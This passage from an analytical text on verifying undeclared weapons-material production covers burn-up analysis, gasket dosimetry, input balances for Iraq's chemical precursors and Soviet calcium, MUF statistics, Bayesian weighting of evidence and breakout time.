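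Real waste tanks are harder to interpret because they usually contain waste from many batches of fuel. Jung and colleagues tested the program on mixtures of two batches. It usually succeeded if at least one had a high burn-up, but mostly failed if both were low (1,500 and 3,000 megawatt-days per tonne). Weapons programmes take their fuel out at even lower burn-ups, so their mixed waste would probably be among the hardest to interpret. Even when the program failed, its results still showed that the burn-up was low, which might be enough to contradict an owner who claimed to have run the reactor only for electricity.

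#### Gaskets from enrichment plants

No comparable method has existed for enrichment plants, although the need is greater. Estimates of how much HEU the world has produced are uncertain by 120 tonnes in either direction, enough for about 5,000 weapons, according to *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021). Earlier researchers had proposed measuring the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the tails. Inspectors would need all the tails, unmixed, and an owner could mislead them by hiding a few containers. Another group suggested analysing corrosion inside the equipment, but the corrosion layers are delicate and also depend on temperature and moisture.

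Connick and colleagues studied gaskets made of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, which seal the joints between pipes in some plants. Uranium gas gives off alpha particles that penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more easily, so the damaged plastic releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234. Enrichment raises its share along with that of uranium-235, so weapons-grade gas does more damage than gas for reactor fuel.

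The researchers irradiated PTFE film with helium ions from an accelerator, in doses like those a gasket would receive, and measured the heat it released. Unirradiated film released 18.9 joules per gram. From their results, they calculated that a year's exposure would raise this to 20.5 joules per gram for uranium enriched to 5 per cent, 22.9 for 20 per cent and 27.3 for 90 per cent. These differences were statistically clear with 10 to 20 measurements at each dose. They concluded that the method could detect less than one weapon's worth of HEU.

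A single gasket would not be enough, because it records only the total dose. A given amount of 90 per cent uranium would do the same damage as about 280 times as much 5 per cent uranium. Inspectors could often rule out that much reactor fuel on other grounds, or they could compare the gasket with a second one from elsewhere in the plant. To detect tampering, they could cut the plastic into slices about a micrometre thick and measure the damage at each depth. An owner could imitate the total dose with another radiation source, but would find it much harder to reproduce the pattern of damage at different depths left by uranium gas.

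All these results came from laboratory tests on new film. A gasket from a working plant would have spent years in contact with a corrosive gas. The way it was manufactured also affects the heat it releases, and inspectors might not know exactly how that was done. They would also need to know the layout of the pipes to convert the dose into an amount of uranium. A gasket contains no evidence from before it was installed, so an owner who replaced the gaskets, or removed the equipment as South Africa did, would remove the evidence of earlier production.

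## Setting a second limit from raw materials

An owner can destroy operating records and replace gaskets, but everything the plant made needed raw materials, and inspectors can often find out where those came from. An input balance turns them into a limit on production that does not depend on the equipment:

input available = starting stock + imports + domestic production − verified other uses − verified losses − remaining stock

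maximum production = input available ÷ smallest input needed per unit of product

Suppose the yeast factory received 1,600 tonnes of molasses, enough for 400 tonnes of yeast at 4 tonnes of molasses per tonne. If inspectors find 120 tonnes of molasses still in the tank and have good evidence that another 80 tonnes spoiled, the factory can have used at most 1,400 tonnes, enough for 350 tonnes of yeast. The owner declared 320 tonnes of yeast, so the most the factory could have hidden falls from 80 tonnes to 30.

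To keep the result a true upper limit, inspectors should subtract only the losses they can verify, because an owner could report molasses as spoiled and then use it. As with electricity, they also have to assume the most efficient process the owner could have had. If a skilled crew cut molasses use by one-eighth, to 3.5 tonnes per tonne of yeast, 1,400 tonnes would be enough for 400 tonnes of yeast, and the limit on hidden production would more than double, back to 80 tonnes.

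The input ceiling is often lower than the equipment ceiling in dual-use industries, where many factories own suitable reactors but few have a reason to buy the specific chemicals a weapon needs. A national input balance also covers plants that inspectors have not found, since a secret plant has to draw on the same supply. The balance works best for an input that few companies sell and ordinary industry hardly uses. In Iraq, for example, it was easier to trace the growth media for anthrax than to determine how the fermenters had been used.

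### Iraq's precursor chemicals

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) tried to draw up an input balance for Iraq's precursors, the chemicals it used to make chemical agents. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), Iraq declared that it had bought or made about 20,150 tonnes of key precursors and used 14,500 tonnes. That should have left 5,650 tonnes, but Iraq declared that only 3,915 remained in January 1991. It suggested that the other 1,735 tonnes might reflect poor records of deliveries and use, or losses through leaks, spills and bad storage.

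The missing 1,735 tonnes were 9 per cent of what Iraq said it had acquired, but 31 per cent of what should have been left. As with South Africa's uranium, inspectors were looking for a small difference between large and uncertain totals.

One chemical, which Iraq used for several agents, had a shortfall of 1,772 tonnes, more than the net figure for all the precursors together, because a few other chemicals had a surplus. By Iraq's figures, it should have had none of another chemical left, yet it destroyed 282 tonnes of it under supervision and said that bombing had destroyed a further 100. A surplus is no more reassuring than a shortfall, because it means that Iraq had acquired more of the chemical than it declared or used less. In 2003 UNMOVIC was still asking Iraq to explain this surplus.

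Inspectors also could not convert the missing tonnage directly into tonnes of agent, because each agent needs several precursors and the scarcest one limits how much can be made. For mustard, the other missing precursors came to about 290 tonnes. UNMOVIC concluded that these, with some unknown part of the 1,772 tonnes, could have been enough to make limited quantities of high-quality agent.

### How much VX Iraq could have made

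Iraq left the nerve agent VX out of its first declarations in 1991 and then admitted only to research. It declared 0.26 tonnes of production in March 1995 and 3.9 tonnes in 1996. Purchase records helped force Iraq to change its account. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) recounts that inspectors who checked Iraq's procurement found it had acquired large quantities of VX precursors, which made little sense for a laboratory project.

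In February 1998 UNSCOM took 15 experts from nine countries to Baghdad to assess the new figure. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), they thought Iraq could have made significant quantities before January 1991, perhaps "as much as 50 to 100 tonnes of VX, albeit of an uncertain quality". That was 13 to 26 times what Iraq had declared.

The experts gave no calculation for this range and argued mostly about Iraq's ability to produce VX. Iraq said its attempts at large-scale production had failed because the VX was impure and soon broke down. The experts saw no credible technical reason for such a failure, since six or seven research teams had worked on VX and the same organisation had already scaled up more difficult processes. This is a good reason to doubt Iraq's account, but it gives little indication of how many tonnes Iraq made.

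The experts also thought that in 1998 Iraq might still have had enough precursors for up to 200 tonnes of VX. An UNSCOM briefing, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Chemical Weapons* (2008), called precursors for 200 tonnes "incongruent" with a declared production of 3.9 tonnes. But 200 tonnes is only an upper limit. Iraq could have bought the precursors and used very few of them, as it said it had. The size of the purchases is better evidence of how much VX Iraq planned to make than of how much it made.

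Iraq used the input balance in its own defence. General Amer al-Sa'adi, who led its delegation at the 1998 meeting, argued that if Iraq had made more VX than it declared, some of one precursor would be missing, and that none was. UNSCOM's figures for that precursor allow a rough check of this claim.

| What happened to the precursor | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Iraq used it in the declared VX production | 8 |
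| Iraq destroyed it in 1991, and inspectors could account for it | 153 |
| Iraq said it destroyed it in 1991, but inspectors could not account for it | 4 |
| Iraq said bombing destroyed it, and inspectors found enough empty barrels | 34 |
| Iraq said bombing destroyed it, but inspectors could not measure the loss | 51 |
| **Total Iraq declared it had acquired** | **250** |

General al-Sa'adi was right about most of the material, but for 55 tonnes of it inspectors had little evidence beyond Iraq's own statements. At the rate of use Iraq declared, 55 tonnes could have made about 27 tonnes of VX, seven times the declared production, and a more efficient process would have made more. The barrels are also fairly weak evidence, because they may already have been empty when they were bombed. The 250-tonne total also came from Iraq, and UNSCOM had found evidence of purchases that Iraq had not declared.

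In March 2003 UNMOVIC reported significant discrepancies in the accounting for every key precursor of VX, and considered this the main unresolved question about Iraq's ability to produce VX. Iraq had made one of these precursors from two other chemicals, and said that bombing had destroyed 374 of the remaining 412 tonnes of those chemicals. UNSCOM had seen evidence of the destruction but could not measure the amount.

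In February 2003 Iraq offered to help settle the matter by measuring the 1.5 tonnes of VX and 55 tonnes of a precursor that it said it had dumped in 1991. UNSCOM had found breakdown products of both in samples from the dump sites, but could not tell from them how much had been dumped. UNMOVIC discussed the proposal but doubted that anyone could still measure the quantities with a reasonable margin of error.

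Even an accurate measurement would not have answered the main questions. If Iraq had dumped all 55 tonnes of the precursor, it might still have had the ingredients to make more. UNMOVIC was less interested in whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes of VX than in whether it had learned to make VX that would not degrade in storage.

Iraq also pointed to an inventory from December 1990 that listed no VX. UNMOVIC noticed that the inventory left out even the VX that Iraq said it had made that year and not yet destroyed. The inventory therefore could not show that there was no other VX.

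The question was never fully settled. According to UNMOVIC, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, also reported that Iraq had not adequately accounted for its VX. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that a full accounting was impossible because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons, chemicals and documents. If Iraq's figure of 3.9 tonnes was true, it had destroyed the best evidence for it. The inspectors were more confident about the period after the Gulf War, when monitoring had given assurance that Iraq was no longer making chemical weapons.

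### Undeclared feed at enrichment plants

An input balance can also add up and still miss production. Suppose the operator of an enrichment plant connects an undeclared cylinder of uranium and collects its product and tails in other undeclared cylinders. The declared feed will still match the declared product and tails, however carefully inspectors weigh them, because none of the undeclared uranium is in the accounts.

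Enriching undeclared uranium uses some of the plant's separative capacity. If a plant can do 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year and its declared production needs only 800, it has 200 left for undeclared feed. Inspectors can therefore use the plant's capacity to set an upper limit on what the uranium balance misses, but only if they know the true capacity.

The standard inspection method for centrifuge plants did not deal with this problem. It came from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1980–83, in which the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom and six countries, including the United States and Japan, agreed on two kinds of check. Inspectors would verify the declared uranium outside the centrifuge halls and visit the halls at no more than two hours' notice, mainly to look for signs of highly enriched uranium.

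An operator who used undeclared feed to make more low-enriched uranium, the plant's normal product, could pass both checks. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, noted that the project had not addressed undeclared feed and that the IAEA began serious work on the problem only in 2005. By their count, inspectors visited each plant up to 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect this kind of production. Like the 3.5 per cent uranium at Yongbyon, the extra uranium would need less further enrichment than natural uranium to reach weapons grade.

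Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed that operators record every cylinder in an electronic "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer that inspectors can read. The operator would enter each cylinder's number, weight and position, and the times when staff connected and disconnected it. Inspectors would arrive at random times and compare the cylinders attached to the plant with the entries. Cameras would show whether anyone had removed a cylinder after learning that inspectors were coming.

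The chance of catching an operator depends on how many days the undeclared cylinders are attached:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − T ÷ 351)^r

Here T is the number of days with undeclared cylinders and r is the number of random inspections in a year. The 351 days exclude two weeks for the annual stocktaking, when the operator knows that inspectors will be there. Boyer and colleagues considered a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, 200 of which the operator secretly used. The operator would need 19 days to make a significant quantity, which for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Thirteen random inspections a year would have a just over 50 per cent chance of catching the operator, which meets the IAEA's goal.

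The same 13 inspections would have a 77 per cent chance of catching an operator who carried on for 38 days to make twice as much. But if the operator could use 400 tonnes of hidden capacity instead of 200, a significant quantity would take only about 10 days to make, and the chance of detection would fall to 31 per cent. Random inspections work best when inspectors have a good estimate of capacity, so that the operator cannot hide much of it.

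Instruments could monitor the plant between visits. Goldston and colleagues recommended weighing the cylinders continuously, but noted that the operator shares control of the scales. They suggested that the IAEA also develop meters, kept under its own seal, to measure the speed of the gas in the main pipes. Inspectors could use the gas's speed and density to calculate the total flow of uranium and compare it with the declared feed. An operator could still claim that part of the plant was shut for maintenance, and sending inspectors every time would be onerous for the IAEA.

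### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In the early Cold War, Western analysts could not visit Soviet nuclear plants, so they tried to estimate the size of the programme from one of its inputs. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes an investigation he took part in. It began in December 1946, when an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Analysts knew that Germany had used calcium to make uranium metal for its wartime reactor project. Within weeks they learned that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant would have to distil it.

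Analysts first had to rule out ordinary uses for the calcium. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio valves, and some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American companies made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year for non-nuclear purposes. German industry had never needed close to 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, and a British survey of civilian uses confirmed there was no innocent explanation.

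Analysts then needed to know how much uranium the calcium could produce. An American manufacturer, Union Carbide, studied the Bitterfeld data and filled gaps from its own experience. Twenty-five tons of distilled calcium would be enough for 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal. In June 1947 the analysts thought the calcium indicated two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts.

By mid-1949 the Soviet Union had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make roughly 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Estimates of Soviet uranium ore pointed to a smaller programme, with 850 tons of uranium as the probable figure and 1,320 tons as the possible one. The official estimate that year followed the ore figures and assumed either a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a reactor of a different type.

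The analysts were wrong to take the lower figure, because the ore estimate was a guess about mines they could not inspect and was too low to serve as a ceiling. Soviet planners had little reason to order far more calcium than their uranium required, so the mismatch suggested that they had more ore than the analysts had estimated. Lowenhaupt admitted that nobody had considered this in 1947, and called the oversight hubris.

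In 1956 the analysts learned that the first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, and that later ones had brought the total to perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the middle of the decade. This was more than they had estimated even from the calcium. Lowenhaupt thought they had missed a clue in the Bitterfeld engineers' plans for a Soviet calcium works, which allowed for doubling the capacity of one part of the plant.

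A British agent at Bitterfeld supplied monthly statistics on every box that left the plant, so the analysts had an excellent count of its shipments. But once the Soviet works could make calcium, that count gave only a minimum for the national supply. The analysts suspected that Soviet production had begun when Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year from July 1948.

The analysts also could not tell from the amount of calcium when the first bomb would be ready. They put the earliest possible date at mid-1950, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. They had based their date on the belief that the first Soviet experimental reactor started in mid- to late 1947, but it started on Christmas Day 1946.

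### How an input ceiling fails

An input sets no limit if the owner can replace it or make it domestically. American producers usually made uranium metal with magnesium instead of calcium, and Lowenhaupt thought he and his colleagues had spent far too much effort looking for a similar switch in the Soviet Union. UNMOVIC knew of at most two useful VX precursors that Iraq could produce itself, so import records could set some limit on Iraq's VX production. But Iraq's own industry could supply all the starting materials for mustard. Iraq was not known to have made mustard that way on an industrial scale, but if it had, even a complete record of its precursor imports would have set no upper limit on the amount.

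Unrecorded imports are more dangerous because they make the limit too low without warning. UNSCOM asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq, but many did not provide the information. UNSCOM could not verify the acquisition of several thousand tonnes of precursors, including several hundred tonnes of chemicals essential for VX. A supplier might not want to admit such a sale even years later, so inspectors cannot assume that the missing records would match the declaration.

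War damage has the opposite effect and makes the ceiling too high to be useful. Iraq said that bombing in 1991 had destroyed 823 tonnes of precursors. UNSCOM found evidence of destruction at the sites and accepted the claim, but it could not confirm the amount. Inspectors making a best estimate could reasonably treat most of those chemicals as lost, but to set a strict ceiling they would have to assume that every tonne was still available unless they could confirm its destruction, even though much of the material had probably burned or leaked away.

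Uncertainty about yield applies to declared production as well as any hidden production. A badly run plant uses more raw material for each tonne of product, so an owner can explain away missing chemicals by claiming that many batches failed. Iraq said it had used 14,500 tonnes of precursors, but UNSCOM could not fully verify its use of them before 1988. If Iraq had used 10 per cent less, it would have had another 1,450 tonnes for undeclared production, almost as much as the discrepancy in the precursor balance.

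## Comparing the estimate with the declaration

An estimate almost never matches a declaration exactly, even when the owner is honest, so inspectors need a way to decide whether the gap indicates undeclared production. The answer depends on how large the error in their own figures could be.

The most developed method comes from nuclear plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. Inspectors use it to check whether declared material is still there, rather than to estimate capacity. For each period, usually a year, they calculate

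MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

MUF, or material unaccounted for, would be zero if nothing had gone missing and every measurement were exact. But all four terms contain some error, so even when nothing is missing, MUF is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely it varies. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, MUF will be within one σ of zero about 68 per cent of the time and within two σ about 95 per cent of the time.

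### The smallest loss inspectors can detect

Inspectors choose a threshold and investigate any MUF above it. The false-alarm probability is the chance that MUF exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing. The detection probability is the chance that MUF exceeds the threshold when a given amount is missing. Raising the threshold lowers both, so inspectors get fewer false alarms but miss more real losses.

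Suppose they accept a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645σ above its average 5 per cent of the time, so they set the threshold at 1.645σ. If the owner then removes an amount L, MUF varies around L instead of zero. For MUF to exceed the threshold 95 per cent of the time, L has to be another 1.645σ above it:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Inspectors can therefore reliably detect a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 times the standard deviation. They would detect a loss equal to the threshold only half the time, and a loss of one standard deviation about a quarter of the time.

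The IAEA once used this formula to estimate what it could realistically detect at each plant, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The IAEA's current glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability. That raises the threshold to 2.33σ and the reliably detectable loss to 3.97σ. Inspectors would wrongly suspect fewer honest owners, but a dishonest owner could take about a fifth more material with the same chance of detection.

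However, an owner cannot safely hide as much as inspectors might miss. The National Research Council considered a country with 100 tonnes of nuclear material, which inspectors could estimate to within 2 tonnes either way with 95 per cent confidence. If the country hid 0.4 tonnes, it would have a 94 per cent chance of escaping statistical detection. If it hid 2 tonnes, its chance would be about even. Inspectors could be 95 per cent sure of detecting a hidden stock only if it were at least about 3.6 tonnes, so neither side could be confident of the outcome between 0.4 and 3.6 tonnes.

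### Why larger plants are harder to verify

A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the overall measurement error is 1 per cent, σ is 80 kilograms. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is 3.3 × 80, or 264 kilograms. That is 33 significant quantities, since the IAEA sets one at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

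These numbers are close to those for a real plant. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that the detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kilograms. Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, noted that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001.

The percentage error may be the same at a small plant and a large one, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not grow with the plant. Inspectors who want to detect the loss of 8 kilograms therefore need much more accurate measurements at a large plant.

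| Plutonium handled in a year | σ with 1% error | Smallest loss reliably detected | Error needed to detect 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 tonnes | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1% |
| 1 tonne | 10 kg | 33 kg | 0.24% |
| 8 tonnes | 80 kg | 264 kg | 0.03% |

Inspectors could instead close the balance more often. If they did so at the 8-tonne plant in each of 50 working weeks, each balance would cover 160 kilograms, with a σ of 1.6 kilograms. They could then detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity.

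The owner could respond by taking a little each week, and inspectors would have to add up the weekly balances to detect the loss. If the weekly errors are random, they partly cancel, and σ for the year is 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kilograms. The detectable loss would then be 37 kilograms instead of 264. But if the error comes from an instrument that always reads 1 per cent high, the weekly errors add up to the same 80 kilograms, and shorter periods don't make slow removal easier to detect. Both calculations leave out errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the end of each week, which matter more as the periods get shorter.

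Those errors are hard to avoid. Emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators who want weekly balances have to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. In 2001, officials from the European inspectorate and the company that ran Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, wrote that such a system was fully operational there. In 2005 the company discovered that a broken pipe had leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant. The leak had gone on for about eight months before the company's safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy. The company then explained that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

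More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Fifty weekly tests with a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent would give an honest plant two or three alarms a year. Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. Goldston and colleagues described an enrichment plant with 24 instruments on its pipes, each of which might report every six hours. That is about 35,000 reports a year, so even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would give 350 false alarms. The researchers therefore wanted extraordinarily low rates and suggested that the IAEA look for several independent signals before sending inspectors at short notice.

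### The American plutonium gap

A large gap can persist even when a government has full access to its own plants and records. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) contains this account:

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Used in weapons and tests, discarded, decayed or transferred | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
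| Stock implied by the records | 97.8 |
| Stock in the inventory | 95.4 |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.4** |

The missing 2.4 tonnes are only about 2 per cent of what the country had acquired, but they amount to 300 significant quantities. Inspectors who found the same gap in another country might well suspect a hidden arsenal.

Most of this gap probably has an innocent explanation. The government published the figure itself, and it has fallen from 2.8 tonnes in 1994 because workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while cleaning out old plants. The department attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that its Rocky Flats plant shipped to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the department's 1996 report, 68 per cent of the 1994 difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurements and calculations of reactor output were less accurate. The sites that handled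 the most plutonium also had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement error. The department says it has always investigated differences for signs of theft.

Some of the plutonium may never have existed. Operators calculated how much their reactors had produced, and if they overestimated, the records would show a loss that never happened. Squassoni and Göttsche make this point in a chapter of the collection edited by Göttsche and Glaser.

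The amount of plutonium in waste is also uncertain enough to reverse the result. The balance includes 7.8 tonnes that operators wrote off as waste, but the U.S. Department of Energy estimates that its waste contains 9.7 tonnes, which would reduce the gap to about 0.5 tonnes. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes. With that figure, the country would have 2.5 tonnes more plutonium than its records account for. The three estimates may not cover exactly the same waste, however.

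A dishonest owner could exploit this uncertainty by reporting stolen material as waste until the books balanced. The IAEA calls unverified entries of this kind "MUF tuners". A MUF close to zero is therefore reassuring only if inspectors have checked the waste.

### Errors that do not average out

Most of the error in a capacity gap comes from assumptions, such as those about yield and utilisation. These errors do not cancel out as random measurement errors do.

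Suppose inspectors measure the output of each of the yeast factory's five vessels separately, with a random error of 10 per cent. Some results will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel and the total will be out by only about 4.5 per cent. If the inspectors assume the same yield for every vessel, and it is 10 per cent too high, the total will also be 10 per cent too high, whether the factory has five vessels or 5,000. Similarly, counting the centrifuges at Natanz more carefully would not have reduced the error from using their nominal output. Estimates for AI clusters have the same problem when analysts assume one utilisation for every chip.

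Inspectors can find and correct an instrument's systematic error by measuring a standard, such as a known weight. They have no such standard for the yield that a plant's staff achieved ten years ago. Experts can estimate a range, but that range is a judgment, so multiplying it by 3.3 would not give a real detection probability.

Inspectors still have to combine their ranges. For the yeast factory, the best estimate was 500 batches × 1 tonne × a utilisation of 0.66, or 330 tonnes. Suppose they are about 95 per cent sure that each factor lies within its range. They can begin by varying one factor at a time and keeping the other two at their most likely values.

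| Factor | Range | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per batch | 0.9–1.1 tonnes | 297–363 tonnes |
| Batches possible in a year | 460–540 | 304–356 tonnes |
| Utilisation | 0.60–0.72 | 300–360 tonnes |

Setting all three factors to their lowest values gives 248 tonnes, and setting them all to their highest gives 428. Both extremes are unlikely if the factors are independent. In that case inspectors can square the three deviations from the best estimate, add the squares and take the square root:

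√(33² + 26² + 30²) ≈ 52 tonnes

The estimate is then 330 tonnes, plus or minus 52. If the factors are not independent, the range should be wider. A skilled crew, for example, might get more yeast from each batch and also finish batches faster. Inspectors should then add those two deviations before squaring, which gives plus or minus 67 tonnes. The declared 320 tonnes is well within either range. Inspectors can also discard any result above 400 tonnes, because the factory did not have enough molasses to make more.

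Changing one factor at a time also shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to alter the conclusion. To have hidden 80 tonnes, the factory must have made 400, which would require a utilisation of 0.80 if the other two factors were right. Inspectors can then check whether the cleaning logs and electricity bills could be consistent with 0.80, which is more useful than asking whether 0.66 is exactly right.

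The method can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. In the original yeast example, a sixth vessel would not raise the 400-tonne ceiling, and molasses for another 200 tonnes would raise it by only 100, but adding both would raise it by 200. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, dealt with this by varying seven inputs together in a model of inspections at plants that turn low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. They found that the effect of one input often depended on the value of another. The chance of detection depended most on the inspectors' measurement accuracy, the amount they were trying to detect and the plant's throughput.

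### How much a gap should change an inspector's mind

Most honest factories have spare capacity, and every factory that hides production needs it, so finding some does little to separate the two. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the owner is hiding production ÷ chance of it if the owner is honest)

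Suppose inspectors start with a 5 per cent probability that a plant's owner is hiding production. The probabilities in the table below are invented, except those for MUF, which are the detection and false-alarm probabilities used earlier.

| Evidence | Chance if hiding production | Chance if honest | Probability of hiding production afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough spare capacity to hide production | 100% | 90% | 5.5% |
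| MUF above the threshold | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Forged delivery records | 30% | 1% | 61% |

The spare capacity barely changes the probability, even though every dishonest owner has it. Forged records change it much more because honest owners hardly ever forge them, even though most dishonest owners in this example do not forge any either.

In the MUF example, an alarm from a test that is right 95 per cent of the time leaves only an even chance that the owner is dishonest, because honest owners are so much more common that their false alarms are as numerous as the real detections. If the inspectors had started with a 1 per cent probability of dishonesty, the same alarm would raise it to only 16 per cent. The National Research Council also noted that how inspectors interpret a discrepancy depends on what they believed beforehand, and that a discrepancy would greatly strengthen the case against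 a country that had already behaved suspiciously. Two inspectors can therefore reasonably disagree about the same discrepancy, so it helps if they state their starting probabilities.

### Past production and breakout

Inspectors may also want to know how long a state would need to make a weapon's worth of material if it decided to, often called its breakout time. This depends on many of the same facts about equipment as an estimate of past production, but inspectors have to use them differently.

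| | Past production | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | What the plant achieved | As high as the state could manage |
| Idle machines | Left out if they never ran | Included if the state could start them in time |
| Declared stock | Subtracted, because it is accounted for | Added, because the state could use it |
| Result | An amount | A length of time |

At its claimed capacity, the hall at Yongbyon would need about seven and a half months to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, under ideal conditions. If North Korea already had 0.6 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, the hall would need about 55 days. This time is the same whether or not North Korea has declared the 0.6 tonnes, so a state can have a short breakout time even if its declaration is accurate.

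At a large commercial plant, the stock of enriched uranium matters even more. Goldston and colleagues calculated that their model plant, with a month's production of 5 per cent enriched uranium in store, could make 13 significant quantities in three days. The operator would first have to reconnect the pipes and let the flow settle, which might take some days. If the operator converted only an eighth of the plant and fed that part from the rest, the plant could make 12 significant quantities a month for as long as natural uranium arrived.

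Negotiators can lengthen breakout time by limiting stocks and equipment, without resolving questions about the past. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's enriched uranium and the number and type of its centrifuges to keep breakout time at a year or more.

Inspectors also need to notice a breakout quickly. The IAEA's goal, as Lyman describes it, is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. But the IAEA estimates that a state could turn these materials into weapon components in 7 to 10 days if they are in metal form, and in one to three weeks if they are pure compounds. An estimate that takes a year to complete would come too late to warn of a breakout, though it may still be valuable as a measure of past production.

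### What inspectors can do about a persistent gap

Inspectors can ask for better measurements. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of the plutonium was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments for measuring it had an error of about 15 per cent, or some 10 kilograms. Even if all 69 kilograms had been there, the IAEA could not have ruled out the loss of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. According to Lyman, the operator agreed only after an American campaign group made the gap public. The work cost $100 million, took about two years, and reduced MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

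If the problem may lie outside the declared plant, better measurements at the plant will not help, and inspectors need access to other sites. Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues (1996), in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, discussed "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites under a possible treaty to end production for weapons. Such inspections can look like accusations, so they suggested making them routine, for example with a quota of two a year for each country. They acknowledged that a fixed quota would be unfair to countries with few facilities. The country that requested an inspection could pay for it if inspectors found no violation, to discourage frivolous requests.

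Dougherty and colleagues also considered a higher detection threshold for countries that already have nuclear weapons. Many of those countries' plants could not be verified to within one significant quantity, and one extra bomb makes less difference to a state with hundreds. A higher threshold would make the treaty easier to verify but would permit larger unexplained losses.

When inspectors suspect an owner is currently misusing a plant, they can escalate within hours. At some enrichment plants, the IAEA can begin with a short-notice visit to the centrifuge halls. If the operator refuses, or inspectors find signs of serious misuse, the agency's head can contact the country's foreign minister and, as a last resort, call a meeting of its governing board. Goldston and colleagues thought the prospect of escalation would strongly deter misuse, but that the agency would lose credibility if it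 demanded access too often. Lyman, by contrast, was concerned about gaps in plutonium accounts, some of which had remained unresolved for years or decades because the agency was reluctant to treat them as violations.

Governments can also leave the past unresolved and limit future production. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium production, although inspectors still did not know how much plutonium it had already separated. For eight years, the freeze kept production at Yongbyon from adding to the possible stock, but it did not show whether North Korea's original declaration was true.

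Sometimes the evidence that would settle the question no longer exists, or is not worth the effort of collecting. In South Africa, the IAEA accepted a small remaining uncertainty and concluded only in 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Inspectors who are less confident can report the material as unaccounted for, as the UN commissions did with Iraq's unexplained stocks. They can also state the size of the gap, the assumptions it depends on and the evidence that would close it.

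## The estimate of Iraq's anthrax and what was found afterwards

Iraq's anthrax production is one of the few cases in which investigators could later check a capacity estimate. UN inspectors calculated two upper limits on Iraq's production in the 1990s and made a more specific estimate in March 2003. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and an American-led team then questioned the scientists and searched the sites.

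### How growth media exposed the programme

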